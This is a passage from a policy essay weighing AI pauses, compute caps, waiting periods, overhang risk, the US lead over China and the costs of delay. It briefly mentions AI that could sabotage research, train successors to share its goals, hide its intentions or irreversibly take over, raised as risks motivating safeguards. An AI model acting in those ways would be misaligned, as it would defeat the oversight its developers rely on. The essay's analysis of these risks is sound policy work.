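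Talk of a slowdown returned in 2025. In December, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) pointed out that the best 50% time horizon METR had measured had risen from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes in a year. Most people hadn't noticed because few of them used coding agents, where the gains were largest, and earlier models already answered everyday questions well. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop and expected them to need another decade of work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

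The sceptics were right about several things, though. Scott Stevenson, who runs a legal AI company, had complained in the Hürriyet Daily News article that some labs relied too much on feeding in more text. Growth in pretraining did slow somewhat, although 80,000 Hours thinks this happened because companies found better uses for their compute. AI is still unreliable. The best models can complete tasks of more than 16 hours with a 50% success rate, but for an 80% success rate the limit is about three hours. They do worse on messy work that requires a lot of context. Benchmark gains don't always help people work faster. The National cites a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025.

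As Ord warned, companies can no longer expand reinforcement learning cheaply from a tiny base, because it now takes up most training compute. But the limits of one method did not justify Marcus and Luccioni's conclusion that AI as a whole was stalling. According to 80,000 Hours, a new source of progress has appeared every year or two. That record covers only a few changes of method, all made while companies were rapidly adding chips and staff. Researchers may find the next method more slowly once that growth ends.

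The sceptical forecast *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* called progress up to OpenAI's o3-mini "pretty slow and incremental". AI has improved too much since then for that description to fit, but the prediction in the title could still come true.

### The argument from a temporary boom

The same limits can also be a reason to pause. If inputs to AI development are growing unusually fast now and must slow around 2030, most of the danger may come in the next few years.

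Limits on chip production may end the boom. AI chips already use around half of the most advanced production capacity, so after another doubling, growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single company, ASML. If ASML's output allowed only 20% more chips a year from 2029, and chips became 30% more efficient each year, compute for AI would grow about 1.5-fold a year, according to 80,000 Hours. Bigger projects also take longer to prepare. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, which would postpone a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. But according to Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, exponential growth could feasibly continue until 2030.

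Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) argues that cost will limit the growth of AI training systems. The computing power of the largest systems has been growing 3.55-fold a year, which would make it 2,000 times greater in 2028 than in 2022. The 2028 system would cost about $140 billion. Staying on trend would require a $770 billion system in 2030, and Nesov thinks companies can't raise that much unless AI has become far more capable by then. If growth came only from cheaper chips, it would fall to 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. One commenter expects AI progress itself to slow visibly only around 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to make full use of new hardware.

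Both authors have given rough probabilities for this. 80,000 Hours gives 40% to transformative AI arriving in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including much later dates. If the 40% covers 2027 to 2029, that is about 13 percentage points a year, followed by 5 a year from 2030 to 2035. The author warns that these estimates can shift by 25 points from one day to the next. Nesov has put the chance of AGI at about 10 percentage points a year from 2027 to 2032, notably lower until 2038, and lower still after that.

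The drop is less steep than it looks from these numbers, because if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2030, the fast scenario has already been ruled out. On the 80,000 Hours figures, the chance that transformative AI arrives in any given year, if it hasn't already, falls from about 16% before 2030 to about 11% afterwards, which is still a substantial risk.

A limit on spending growth is more effective during the boom than after it. Suppose a dangerous ability requires 100 times as much compute as today's largest systems. Companies would reach that level in 3.6 years if compute kept growing 3.55-fold a year, but in nearly 14 years if spending were frozen and compute grew only 1.4-fold a year. Freezing spending now would add about ten years, although better algorithms would shorten both times. The same freeze after the boom would add nothing, because spending would already have stopped rising.

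*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reaches a related result using OpenAI's forecasts of its spending up to 2030. Slower compute growth causes the longest delays for milestones that involve long tasks and high reliability, because models reach those milestones after the slowdown has begun. Models reach nearer milestones before then, so a natural slowdown gives the least protection against the dangers that would arrive soonest.

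A weakness of the boom argument is that money runs out when spending reaches a certain level, regardless of the date. A one-year halt that also froze investment might only postpone the boom by a year, and one that let chips pile up would leave an overhang of unused computing power.

The boom could also last longer. 80,000 Hours puts annual frontier AI revenue at about $100 billion and calculates that it would reach $10 trillion around 2030 if it kept growing at its past rate. That would pay for far larger systems. Investors would have good reason to keep funding very capable models, so a shortage of money would stop AI companies mainly if their models turned out to be less useful than they hope. Such models would probably be less dangerous too.

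### When is a pause redundant?

The effect of a pause depends largely on whether AI research can keep accelerating by itself and whether companies can reach dangerous capabilities during the boom.

| | Dangerous capability near | Dangerous capability far |
|---|---|---|
| Research loop self-sustaining | A pause holds off very fast progress, if it starts early and covers AI-run research as well as training | A full pause may be early, but limits on AI-run research can stop companies from covering the distance in months |
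| Research loop not self-sustaining | The natural slowdown comes too late. A pause gives time to prepare safeguards, and scarcer inputs may slow progress afterwards | A general pause mostly adds cost. A rule with a danger threshold costs little and may never apply |

Natural limits make a pause redundant only if the feedback loop can't sustain itself and dangerous capabilities are far away. In that case, a pause might even backfire. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* argues that halting ever larger training runs is probably counterproductive if dangerous AI will need a very different kind of algorithm, presumably because researchers would start looking for one. A commenter replied that better language models would speed up that search too, which is a reason to restrain them anyway.

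Evidence about the research loop could change which row applies. Estimates of r range from below 1 to above it, and the feedback seen in 2026 doesn't show which is right. Continued acceleration after compute growth slows would be clearer evidence, but waiting until 2030 for it would mean not pausing during the years when a pause could help most. A company could get evidence sooner by holding chips and staff fixed in part of its research.

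Three kinds of evidence are most useful for judging how near the dangers are: whether reinforcement learning starts to work well on tasks without checkable answers, whether 80% time horizons catch up with 50% horizons, and how models do on tests of particular dangers. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. A sceptic who accepts the direction but doubts the speed could reasonably treat AI takeover as a distant danger. It is hard to treat hacking as distant after the attack on Hugging Face.

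## How much would a pause or a speed limit slow AI?

Anthropic's decision to postpone the pretraining of its next model by six weeks probably delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to Lifland's modelling. The delay is short because a rule slows progress only to the extent that it restricts an input progress depends on, and most of Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Other rules could slow AI much more, depending on how strongly progress responds to compute, what accumulates while the rule is in force, and how soon rivals catch up.

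### How the pace depends on compute

Suppose the speed of AI progress is proportional to C^a, where C is the compute a company uses for research and a is a constant. If a is 0.5, cutting compute to a quarter halves the speed. The table shows the remaining speed for other values of a.

| Exponent a | Compute cut to a half | Cut to a quarter | Cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 71% | 56% |
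| 0.5 | 71% | 50% | 32% |
| 0.78 | 58% | 34% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% |

To halve the pace, a government would have to remove half of the compute if a is 1, but fifteen-sixteenths if a is 0.25.

The exponent of 0.78 comes from *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post that uses the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's simulation of how AI takes over AI research. The post estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times (exponents of 0.54 to 0.90). Research compute here includes experiments, AI researchers and the training of finished models, all cut in the same proportion. The slowdown is measured against a company whose compute stays fixed, and it would be larger if measured against one that keeps buying chips.

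In this model, AI improves through training, and better software makes each unit of training count for more. A tenfold cut in compute therefore slows progress tenfold at first. But researchers keep finding better methods, though less quickly, and the pace recovers partway as the remaining chips become more productive. If experiment compute is the research effort in the idea production function, the slowdown from a k-fold cut settles at

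k^((λ+β)/(1+β))

With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, a tenfold cut makes progress 5.6 times slower. With β at 0.2 it is 3.8 times slower, and with β at 3 it is 7.5 times slower. The cut slows progress more when ideas quickly become harder to find, because the company then can't easily make up for missing chips with better methods. So someone who thinks AI research has steep diminishing returns should expect a compute cap to work well, even if they see less need for one.

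The figure of six is uncertain because it depends on a poll of AI researchers about how much software progress relies on experiments, and even more on the current speed of software progress, which nobody knows well. The post also assumes that companies never have to restart training from scratch, so the real slowdown is probably somewhat larger. If the cut came two years before AI could do all of a company's programming, the estimate would drop to about five.

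With an exponent of 0.78, actual proposals would slow progress substantially. Larsen and Dean's illustrative cap, which lowers the share of compute spent on capabilities from 64% to 19%, would reduce the pace to about 39% of what it would otherwise be. Lifland and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety research. They assume that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities would, so together with the 5% left over, the effective capabilities share would be 10%. Going from 64% to 10% would make progress a little over four times slower.

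### Waiting periods and a postponed training run

The AI Futures Project has also estimated how much other rules would delay particular milestones. The first milestone in the table is an AI that is as good at AI research as the best people and could fully automate that research. The second is an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
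|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide distributions. For the longer period, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably slow AI less. The 14-day estimate assumes that the rule stays in force throughout the automation of AI research, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. Gould and Bostock's estimate, mentioned earlier, is of similar size. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

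Because research continues with the previous model, a wait of w days costs less than w days of progress. If the new model would make research m times as fast, the company loses

w · (1 − 1/m)

days. With a 60-day wait, it loses 20 days if the new model would speed up research by half, and 40 days if it would triple the speed. A single wait can't cost more than 60 days, but the losses add up over successive models. This is why the delays in the table grow from about one day per day of waiting at the first milestone to about two at the second.

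Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They think people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept this rule, since such skeptics should expect it to slow progress very little.

Anthropic's six-week delay achieves so little because it leaves nearly every input in place. According to felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the final training run uses only about 10% of research and development compute, though that figure comes mainly from one company in one year. Even if the chips meant for the run stood idle for six weeks, research would continue with 90% of its compute. At an exponent of 0.78, research would proceed at 92% of its former pace, so the company would lose about three days. In practice, it can use the chips for experiments, and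 the run will benefit from whatever its researchers discover before January. Lifland thinks his estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

Amodei called the same delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Both judgements can be right, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over its competitors while making little difference to when anyone reaches a dangerous capability.

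### When each rule takes effect

The timing of a delay matters as well as its length, because a month gained just before AI becomes dangerous may be worth more than one gained years earlier. Safety researchers can study a danger more easily in models that are close to posing it, and more capable models can help with the research.

A cap that limits research to a fixed share of compute does badly by this standard. Lifland and colleagues estimate that most of the time it gains comes while AI is still relatively weak. A rule requiring companies to use older models for research allows faster progress early on and slower progress later, when AI does more of the research. It also delays AI becoming capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

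In principle, a capability threshold could delay AI development at the point where a delay is needed, but nobody can estimate in advance how long the delay would last, because that depends on how quickly safety research succeeds. The think tank IFP has proposed a similar rule for automated research. If an activity passed a threshold for severe risk, the government would encourage companies to move the compute and staff used for it to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely.

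Thresholds suit Amodei's view of the problem, because he thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and monitor their models, and is not fixed. If he is right, a threshold tied to safeguards stops only the models whose safeguards are inadequate, while a general slowdown also holds back careful work. Amodei rejects a pause partly because it would give up some of AI's benefits and of the lead over authoritarian states, and a threshold gives up less of both.

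In August, Lifland and colleagues thought that a well-run system of this kind would be best. Companies would have to argue, with evidence, that their work stays below a permitted level of risk, and outside assessors would judge this "safety case". Such a system could also reward precautions other than going slowly, such as withdrawing a model that staff catch misbehaving or using designs whose reasoning people can read.

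But the same group listed serious problems with it. Their example of a limit is a 1% chance per month that AI irreversibly takes over. Assessors would have to estimate that chance without having seen such an event. Companies would press assessors for favourable verdicts, and a hostile government could use a subjective test to punish a company it disliked. By December the group had published a post titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, and Lifland lists the choice between thresholds and compute caps among his disagreements with Amodei.

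Compute caps avoid most of these judgements, since an auditor can count chips and everyone faces the same limit. felipecalerof warns, though, that a company could label research as customer service, or split itself into several firms to escape a per-company limit. Auditors of a waiting period would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

The group's change of emphasis seems reasonable while risk assessment is so immature. Thresholds and caps can also be combined. For example, felipecalerof would cap research compute, tax it progressively below the cap, and let companies with an approved safety case use more.

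### Would better algorithms defeat a compute cap?

Any fixed cap on training runs, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, weakens as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold improvement a year from data up to 2023, and *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* puts the present rate at perhaps tenfold. After three years of threefold improvement, a training run at the cap would be as good as one 27 times larger with the original algorithms. With tenfold improvement, it would be as good as one 1,000 times larger.

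A cap on training runs alone would therefore remove only part of AI progress. If training compute would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. With training compute frozen, effective compute would still grow threefold a year, which is about 42% of the original pace on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead, about 60% of the pace would remain.

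This assumes that the cap doesn't affect algorithmic progress, which is disputed. Researchers find better methods mostly by running experiments, so a cap on *all* research compute slows algorithmic progress as well. In the AI Futures Model, experiment compute accounts for almost all of the research effort while AI is taking over the work. A tenfold cut in total research compute would then eventually slow algorithmic progress about sixfold too, reducing a tenfold yearly improvement to about 1.5-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes a similar assumption.

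The evidence for this assumption is mixed. Some methods work only at large scale. felipecalerof gives the example of training models to reason, which would not have worked on a model as small as GPT-2 (from 2019), however many experiments researchers ran. Barnett's finding that compute-intensive innovations need twice as much compute each year also suggests that a fixed cap would rule out more and more of them. But Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow algorithmic progress much, because many of the 36 innovations he catalogued needed little compute. Companies also learn from one another and from published research, so a cap on only the largest companies would leave some of the search for new methods unrestricted.

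Training compute is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that training in reasoning can improve a model more per unit of compute than other late-stage training. Companies also spend compute on related techniques, such as distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. A model's abilities also depend on the tools it can use, such as web search or a programming environment. A cap on total research compute would cover reasoning training and distillation, but not a customer who gives an existing model better tools.

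Better algorithms would probably make a cap on research compute less effective but not useless. A cap that covers only training runs is much weaker, and a government that chose one would have to keep lowering it just to hold capabilities steady.

### Overhang

Chips and methods that accumulate during a pause can make up for some of the lost time once it ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute would cause unusually fast progress later only if the limit ends suddenly (or someone evades it) and AI can largely catch up with where it would have been.

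Suppose a one-year pause stops all progress in AI software while companies' stock of chips triples. With the exponent at 0.78, research then restarts about 2.4 times faster than when it stopped. Progress that would have taken a year with the old stock of chips now takes five months. It is therefore complete 17 months after the pause began instead of 12, so the year-long pause delays it by only five months. If the dangerous capabilities emerge during those five months of faster research, people also have less time to deal with them as they appear.

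For this reason felipecalerof opposes short, early pauses, including the six-month pause proposed in 2023. In this view, the important time is the "critical window", when AI is close enough to a danger for preparation to be most useful. A slowdown lengthens the window only if it continues through it. A full pause could still be right if the dangers arrive abruptly and without warning signs, or if the preparations would take so long that only a halt would give enough time.

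Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies the same reasoning to a much longer pause. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to stop software progress in about 2030 while they keep adding compute, which could help make AI safer. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project itself estimates that each tenfold increase speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. The explosion would therefore be 25 times faster if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in the first case and a day in the second.

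How much this matters depends partly on what limits AI research. If an intelligence explosion was coming anyway and would almost certainly have ended badly, a faster one hardly makes things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the stockpiled compute could cause the one that the pause was meant to avoid.

The AI Futures Project would protect the agreement by placing each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy them, since both sides would lose their data centres and much of their economies. It leans towards stopping hardware growth first and letting software advance slowly, but software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* makes the general point that reducing one overhang tends to increase another.

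Several things would make an overhang smaller. Chips get cheaper partly because companies make so many of them, so a slowdown of several years would also slow hardware progress by reducing demand. AI companies are also short of compute now, and customers would use much of what a pause freed up. felipecalerof thinks both effects are hard to predict. A government has more control over how the pause ends. If it raised a cap gradually instead of lifting it all at once, AI Impacts' first condition wouldn't hold unless someone cheated. But a larger overhang makes cheating more tempting, because breaking the limit costs less and brings a larger jump in capability.

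### Rivals and the length of the US lead

A rule that binds only American companies delays a capability only until someone else develops it. Estimates of how long that would take mostly fall within a year:

| Estimate of the US lead over China | Source |
|---|---|
| 6.5 months, from dozens of tests of AI models | 80,000 Hours |
| 7 months between public releases, plus perhaps 2 for unreleased US models | ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data |
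| 4 to 8 months | Lifland and colleagues |
| Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei, according to Freedom Bunker |
| 13 to 14 months if China could not learn from US companies | ChinaTalk |

The best American models have a similar lead over freely available ones. Most of China's leading AI companies publish their best models for anyone to download, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Anyone may therefore be able to download a model that can do what the best American models could do about six months earlier, and a pause cannot remove models that people already have.

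The last row of the table matters most for a pause, because it suggests that about half of China's position depends on American progress. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The companies distil American models, buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and copy methods that others have shown to work. IFP estimates that US companies' 16-fold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation cancels half of that lead. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

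If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy, so they slow down too. Lifland and colleagues estimate that even if the United States halted completely, China would need about a year to catch up, which is longer than the present gap.

A compute cap would also reduce the US lead by less than one might expect. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so on IFP's figures each doubling adds a little over three months. If US companies gave up three-quarters of their research compute, the lead from compute would shrink from 13 months to six and a half. If distillation still cancelled half of that, about three months would remain. ChinaTalk concludes that the US would probably keep its lead under such a restriction, but three months leaves little room for error in these estimates.

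American companies have begun to make distillation harder. Anthropic has early evidence that measures such as hiding its models' full reasoning have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around this. ChinaTalk points out that a model that writes software still has to show the customer its code and most of its actions, and Chinese companies can train on those. Programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

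Theft could erase a lead. Lifland and colleagues don't think any US company can yet protect a model from a determined government, so racing ahead might give China the same capabilities almost immediately. A company that slowed down while improving its security could have a longer lead when it mattered.

Amodei has written that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and finding that nobody had a clear answer. Without one, policymakers can always insist on getting further ahead before slowing down. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, mainly because China may not push the frontier much further after catching up.

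The waiting periods that Amodei proposes would cause a delay of two to five months, which is within most of these estimates. With a tenfold cut in research compute, American companies would make about two months' progress a year, and if Chinese companies somehow kept their full pace, they would close a seven-month gap in a little over eight months. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the United States can gain at most about a year by acting alone. An agreement that included China could gain years or even decades, but it would also let far more unused compute pile up.

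## What would a delay cost?

If AI were going to raise economic growth from 2% to 5% a year, a two-year delay would reduce total output over the following decade by about 70% of one year's output. More people would also die if AI was going to improve medicine. Both losses depend on what would happen without better AI and how soon people would have started using it. How much the delay would have to reduce risk to make up for these losses is partly a moral question, because it depends on questions such as whether people who don't exist yet count.

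### Growth without AI

A delay does more harm if growth is going to slow down without AI. In most fields, research effort has to keep rising to sustain the same rate of improvement, and it can't rise forever if the population falls. In 2022 Charles Jones found that in growth models of this kind, a permanently shrinking population makes income per person level off, rather than keep rising more slowly, as the population gradually declines toward zero.

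The idea production function shows why. If research effort shrinks at a rate of n a year, technology approaches a final level A_max that it never passes:

(A_max / A₀)^β = 1 + β · g₀ / (λ · n)

Here A₀ and g₀ are the level and growth rate of technology at the start. Suppose that technology grows 1% a year now, effort shrinks 0.5% a year, λ is 1 and β is 3. Technology would then eventually level off at 1.9 times today's level, and after 75 years it would be growing by about 0.24% a year. If β were 1.5 instead, it would level off at 2.5 times today's level.

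Research effort won't necessarily fall as soon as the population does, because only a small share of people do research and that share can still rise. The levelling-off is therefore something later generations may face, and a weak reason to hurry over the next few years.

William MacAskill made a broader argument about stagnation in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He worries less about lost income than about humanity getting stuck at a dangerous level of technology, able to engineer pandemics but not yet able to protect itself from them. He compares this to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if they stay still. If the risk of catastrophe at that level were 0.1% a year, the risk over a thousand years would be 63%. AI could prevent stagnation by taking over research as the number of human researchers fell. This is a good argument against giving up advanced AI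 for centuries, but at the same annual risk, a two-year delay adds only 0.2%.

### Output lost in a two-year delay

An economy that produces 100 units a year will produce 1,321 units over the next ten years if growth rises to 5% immediately. If growth stays at 2% for two more years before rising to 5%, it will produce 1,249. The difference, calculated before rounding the totals, is about 71 units, or 71% of initial annual output. For the United States, which produces a little over $30 trillion a year, that is more than $20 trillion.

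By the tenth year, output is 5.6% lower than it would have been without a delay, and the gap remains as long as the economy grows at the same rate on both paths. The table shows the loss at other growth rates.

| Growth without AI | Growth with AI | Loss over ten years, as a share of one year's output | Shortfall in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 11% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 5% | 71% | 5.6% |
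| 0.5% | 5% | 106% | 8.4% |
| 2% | 10% | 238% | 14.0% |

The loss depends mostly on how much AI adds to growth. The first row matches the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, in which weak links hold the economy back, and even a two-year delay causes a fairly small loss. In the third row, the economy stagnates without AI, which raises the loss by about half.

These figures apply only if a two-year pause delays growth by two years. An overhang could shorten the delay, as in the earlier example where a year-long pause set progress back by only five months. That would reduce the loss, though faster progress after the pause could create new dangers.

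### Electricity in 1880

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, thinks pause advocates underestimate what they would be stopping. (He is not the Barnett who catalogued algorithmic innovations.) Many of them say they favour technology in general, except AI. In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, he argues that AI able to replace workers would raise growth at least tenfold in simple growth models, so nearly all further improvement in living standards would come from it. He compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, because electricity was a single technology that most later ones depended on.

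The comparison is fair if AI can replace most workers. Electricity also shows how easy it is to overlook the cost of a delay. Stopping work on electricity for two years in 1880 would have done almost no economic harm at the time, because it raised productivity mainly between 1920 and 1970, but it might have delayed all of those gains by two years.

However, a pause in frontier AI would be milder than Barnett's comparison suggests, because people would keep using and adapting existing models. The equivalent in 1880 would have been to let cities install existing generators but hold back more powerful ones. Electricity also never threatened to kill everyone, and a reader of Barnett's essay replied that people should accept a lower income if it notably reduces the risk that AI will.

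Elmore and De Simone, who work for the campaign group PauseAI US, reject the idea that a pause is a loss of progress. They write that people want a new aircraft above all to be safe, and that a door falling off in mid-air is not progress. They consider nuclear weapons a closer comparison for AI than earlier consumer technologies. Their argument is a reason to think a pause could be worthwhile, but patients would still have to wait longer for treatments.

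### Could a pause become permanent?

Barnett also worries that a pause might not end. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that laws would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Governments could do this openly or through rules so strict that nobody could meet them. They could also keep extending a temporary pause. In 2011, for example, Germany suspended some nuclear plants for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.

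He thinks an AI pause would be extended by default because nobody can prove that a model is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. The growing overhang would make governments more reluctant to lift the pause. Meanwhile, training would get cheaper, and he argues that eventually only a worldwide police state could stop everyone from building advanced AI.

Some readers replied that people and governments would abandon a pause long before they accepted a police state. Another reader supported permanent restrictions but wanted to exempt any type of AI that experts had found to be safe. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* also rejects the idea that stopping AI would lead to ruin or tyranny, and points out that growth and innovation can continue in other industries.

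Even a small chance of a permanent pause adds a lot to the expected cost. After 50 years, an economy growing at 2% produces 77% less than one growing at 5%. If a pause planned for two years has a 5% chance of lasting 50, the expected shortfall in output in the fiftieth year rises from 5.6% to about 9%.

That chance depends largely on how a pause is supposed to end. A 60-day waiting period ends without anyone having to prove anything. Elmore and De Simone suggest several conditions the world might have to meet before even considering building superintelligence, including broad consensus, such as through a worldwide referendum. Barnett's fear seems justified for a pause on those terms, though supporters of such a pause may not mind if it never ends.

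### If adoption is slow

People who expect AI to spread slowly have a reason to think that a delay would sacrifice few benefits. US workers used generative AI for only a small share of their working hours in 2025, and most employers could spend years learning to use the models that already exist.

Whether slow adoption limits the harm from a delay depends on why adoption is slow. If every new model takes five years to reach most firms, each model released after a two-year pause still reaches them two years late, and the loss just comes five years later. If firms have a backlog of useful models they haven't had time to adopt, they can keep working through it during the pause and lose little or nothing. A pause could even help them if AI companies moved chips from research to serving customers.

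Both situations probably exist. Programmers and AI researchers adopt new models within weeks, while hospitals and courts have a long backlog. If a fifth of the gains in the 2%-to-5% example came from users who are always waiting for the next model, and everyone else had a backlog longer than the pause, the loss would be about 14% of a year's output instead of 71%.

A 2023 proposal on the forum LessWrong relied on the backlog view. It called for training compute to grow by no more than 58% a year (0.2 orders of magnitude), which would double it every 18 months. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, had suggested the figure. The proposal assumed that the economy needed 5 to 10 years to absorb ChatGPT in its original form, because prices, jobs and education change slowly, and that anything faster would bring shocks but no extra benefit. Under the limit, OpenAI would have released GPT-4 in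 March 2029 instead of March 2023, and the proposal claimed that the social and economic benefits would have been the same.

Readers objected that firms don't have to absorb each model in turn. A company that starts using AI in 2024 can go directly to the best model available, just as some poor countries went straight to mobile phones without building landlines.

The evidence since then partly supports both sides. Frontier training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. By the end of 2026, the limit would have allowed training runs only about a third as large as GPT-4's. If algorithms had still improved threefold a year, the best models would have been about as good as those of mid-2024, before reasoning models and capable coding agents. Yet frontier AI companies now earn roughly $100 billion a year, and about 96% of that comes from growth since the end of 2024. Some of that growth would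 have happened anyway, but many customers are paying for things the older models couldn't do.

Faster progress has therefore brought some benefit. But $100 billion is about 0.3% of US output, and many of the customers are outside the US. US total factor productivity grew 0.8% in 2025. So far, holding back frontier models would have hurt programmers considerably but had little effect on the wider economy. A delay will do more harm to the wider economy if firms finish adapting to AI and start waiting for better models.

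### Lives lost to later cures

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 124 million in two years. If AI would eventually let doctors postpone a tenth of those deaths by at least a few years, about 12 million people would lose those years of life if that medicine arrived two years late.

Long clinical trials wouldn't necessarily reduce this number. If a cure arrives in 2042 instead of 2040 because the AI that helped find it came two years late, the people who die in between miss it, however long the trials took. The loss is smaller if the bottleneck is a shortage of trial sites or patients, because researchers would still have a backlog of drugs to test. It is also smaller if a pause exempts specialised AI for biology or leaves researchers with models that are good enough for their work.

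Economists sometimes put a price on years of life, and Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses about $250,000 for a year of life in the United States. Around three million Americans die each year. If a tenth of those who died during a two-year delay could otherwise have had ten more years, the loss would be about $1.5 trillion, far less than the $20 trillion of lost output. If AI could have prevented half of the deaths and given each person 30 more years, the loss would be more than $22 trillion. The health cost is therefore larger than the lost output only if AI extends lives a great deal.

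### Future people

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who counts possible people equally should accept very long delays in settling space for tiny gains in safety. An enormous number of people could live in space, so every year of delay loses a huge number of possible lives. But extinction would lose the entire future, which could last for billions of years. If a future of a billion years is at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a delay of 10 million years.

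This depends on not discounting the future. If people value each later year 1% less than the one before, reducing the risk by one percentage point makes up for only about one year of delay. Barnett also disputes the assumption that a civilisation delayed by millions of years would be just as valuable. He argues that if human values are so fragile that they might be lost with AI, they could also be lost over millions of years of cultural and biological change.

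The philosopher Toby Ord questions whether faster progress is good even without any delay in reaching space. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines moving all of civilisation's progress forward by a year and asks how this affects the total quality of life over human history. The answer depends on how history ends:

- If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, faster progress replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final, presumably better, quality.
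- If progress itself leads to the end, for example through a deadly invention, the end also comes a year earlier. Humanity then loses a year at today's quality and gets nothing in return, like someone who skips an early song on an album and hears all the others sooner.

A delay reverses these results. If AI would end human history, delaying it by a year adds a year of life as it is now. Ord doesn't claim that progress is bad or say which kind of ending is more likely. A pause in AI development wouldn't delay all progress equally, since researchers could continue to improve vaccines and other safeguards.

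An answer on the Progress Forum, *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that growth could make humanity safer. He suggests that people may now be advanced enough to destroy themselves but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period, even if it raises the risk for a while. The argument resembles MacAskill's worry about the climber. It works only if AI brings protection sooner than new dangers.

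### People alive now

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who are already alive and reaches a very different conclusion. They will all die without new medicine, so he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then raises their life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone is below 97%. If it would give them only 60 years, that chance must be below 33%.

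Waiting can make the launch safer, so Bostrom also calculates when to stop waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. People live longest on average if the launch happens as soon as the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then once the risk of AI killing everyone falls to 19%, another year of delay does more harm through ordinary deaths than it does good through safety work.

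The table shows some of the best waiting times from the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last two columns discount future years of life by 3% a year, and the last one also makes life after the launch twice as good.

| Starting risk | Yearly cut in the remaining risk | No discounting | Discounting | Discounting and better life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
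| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None |
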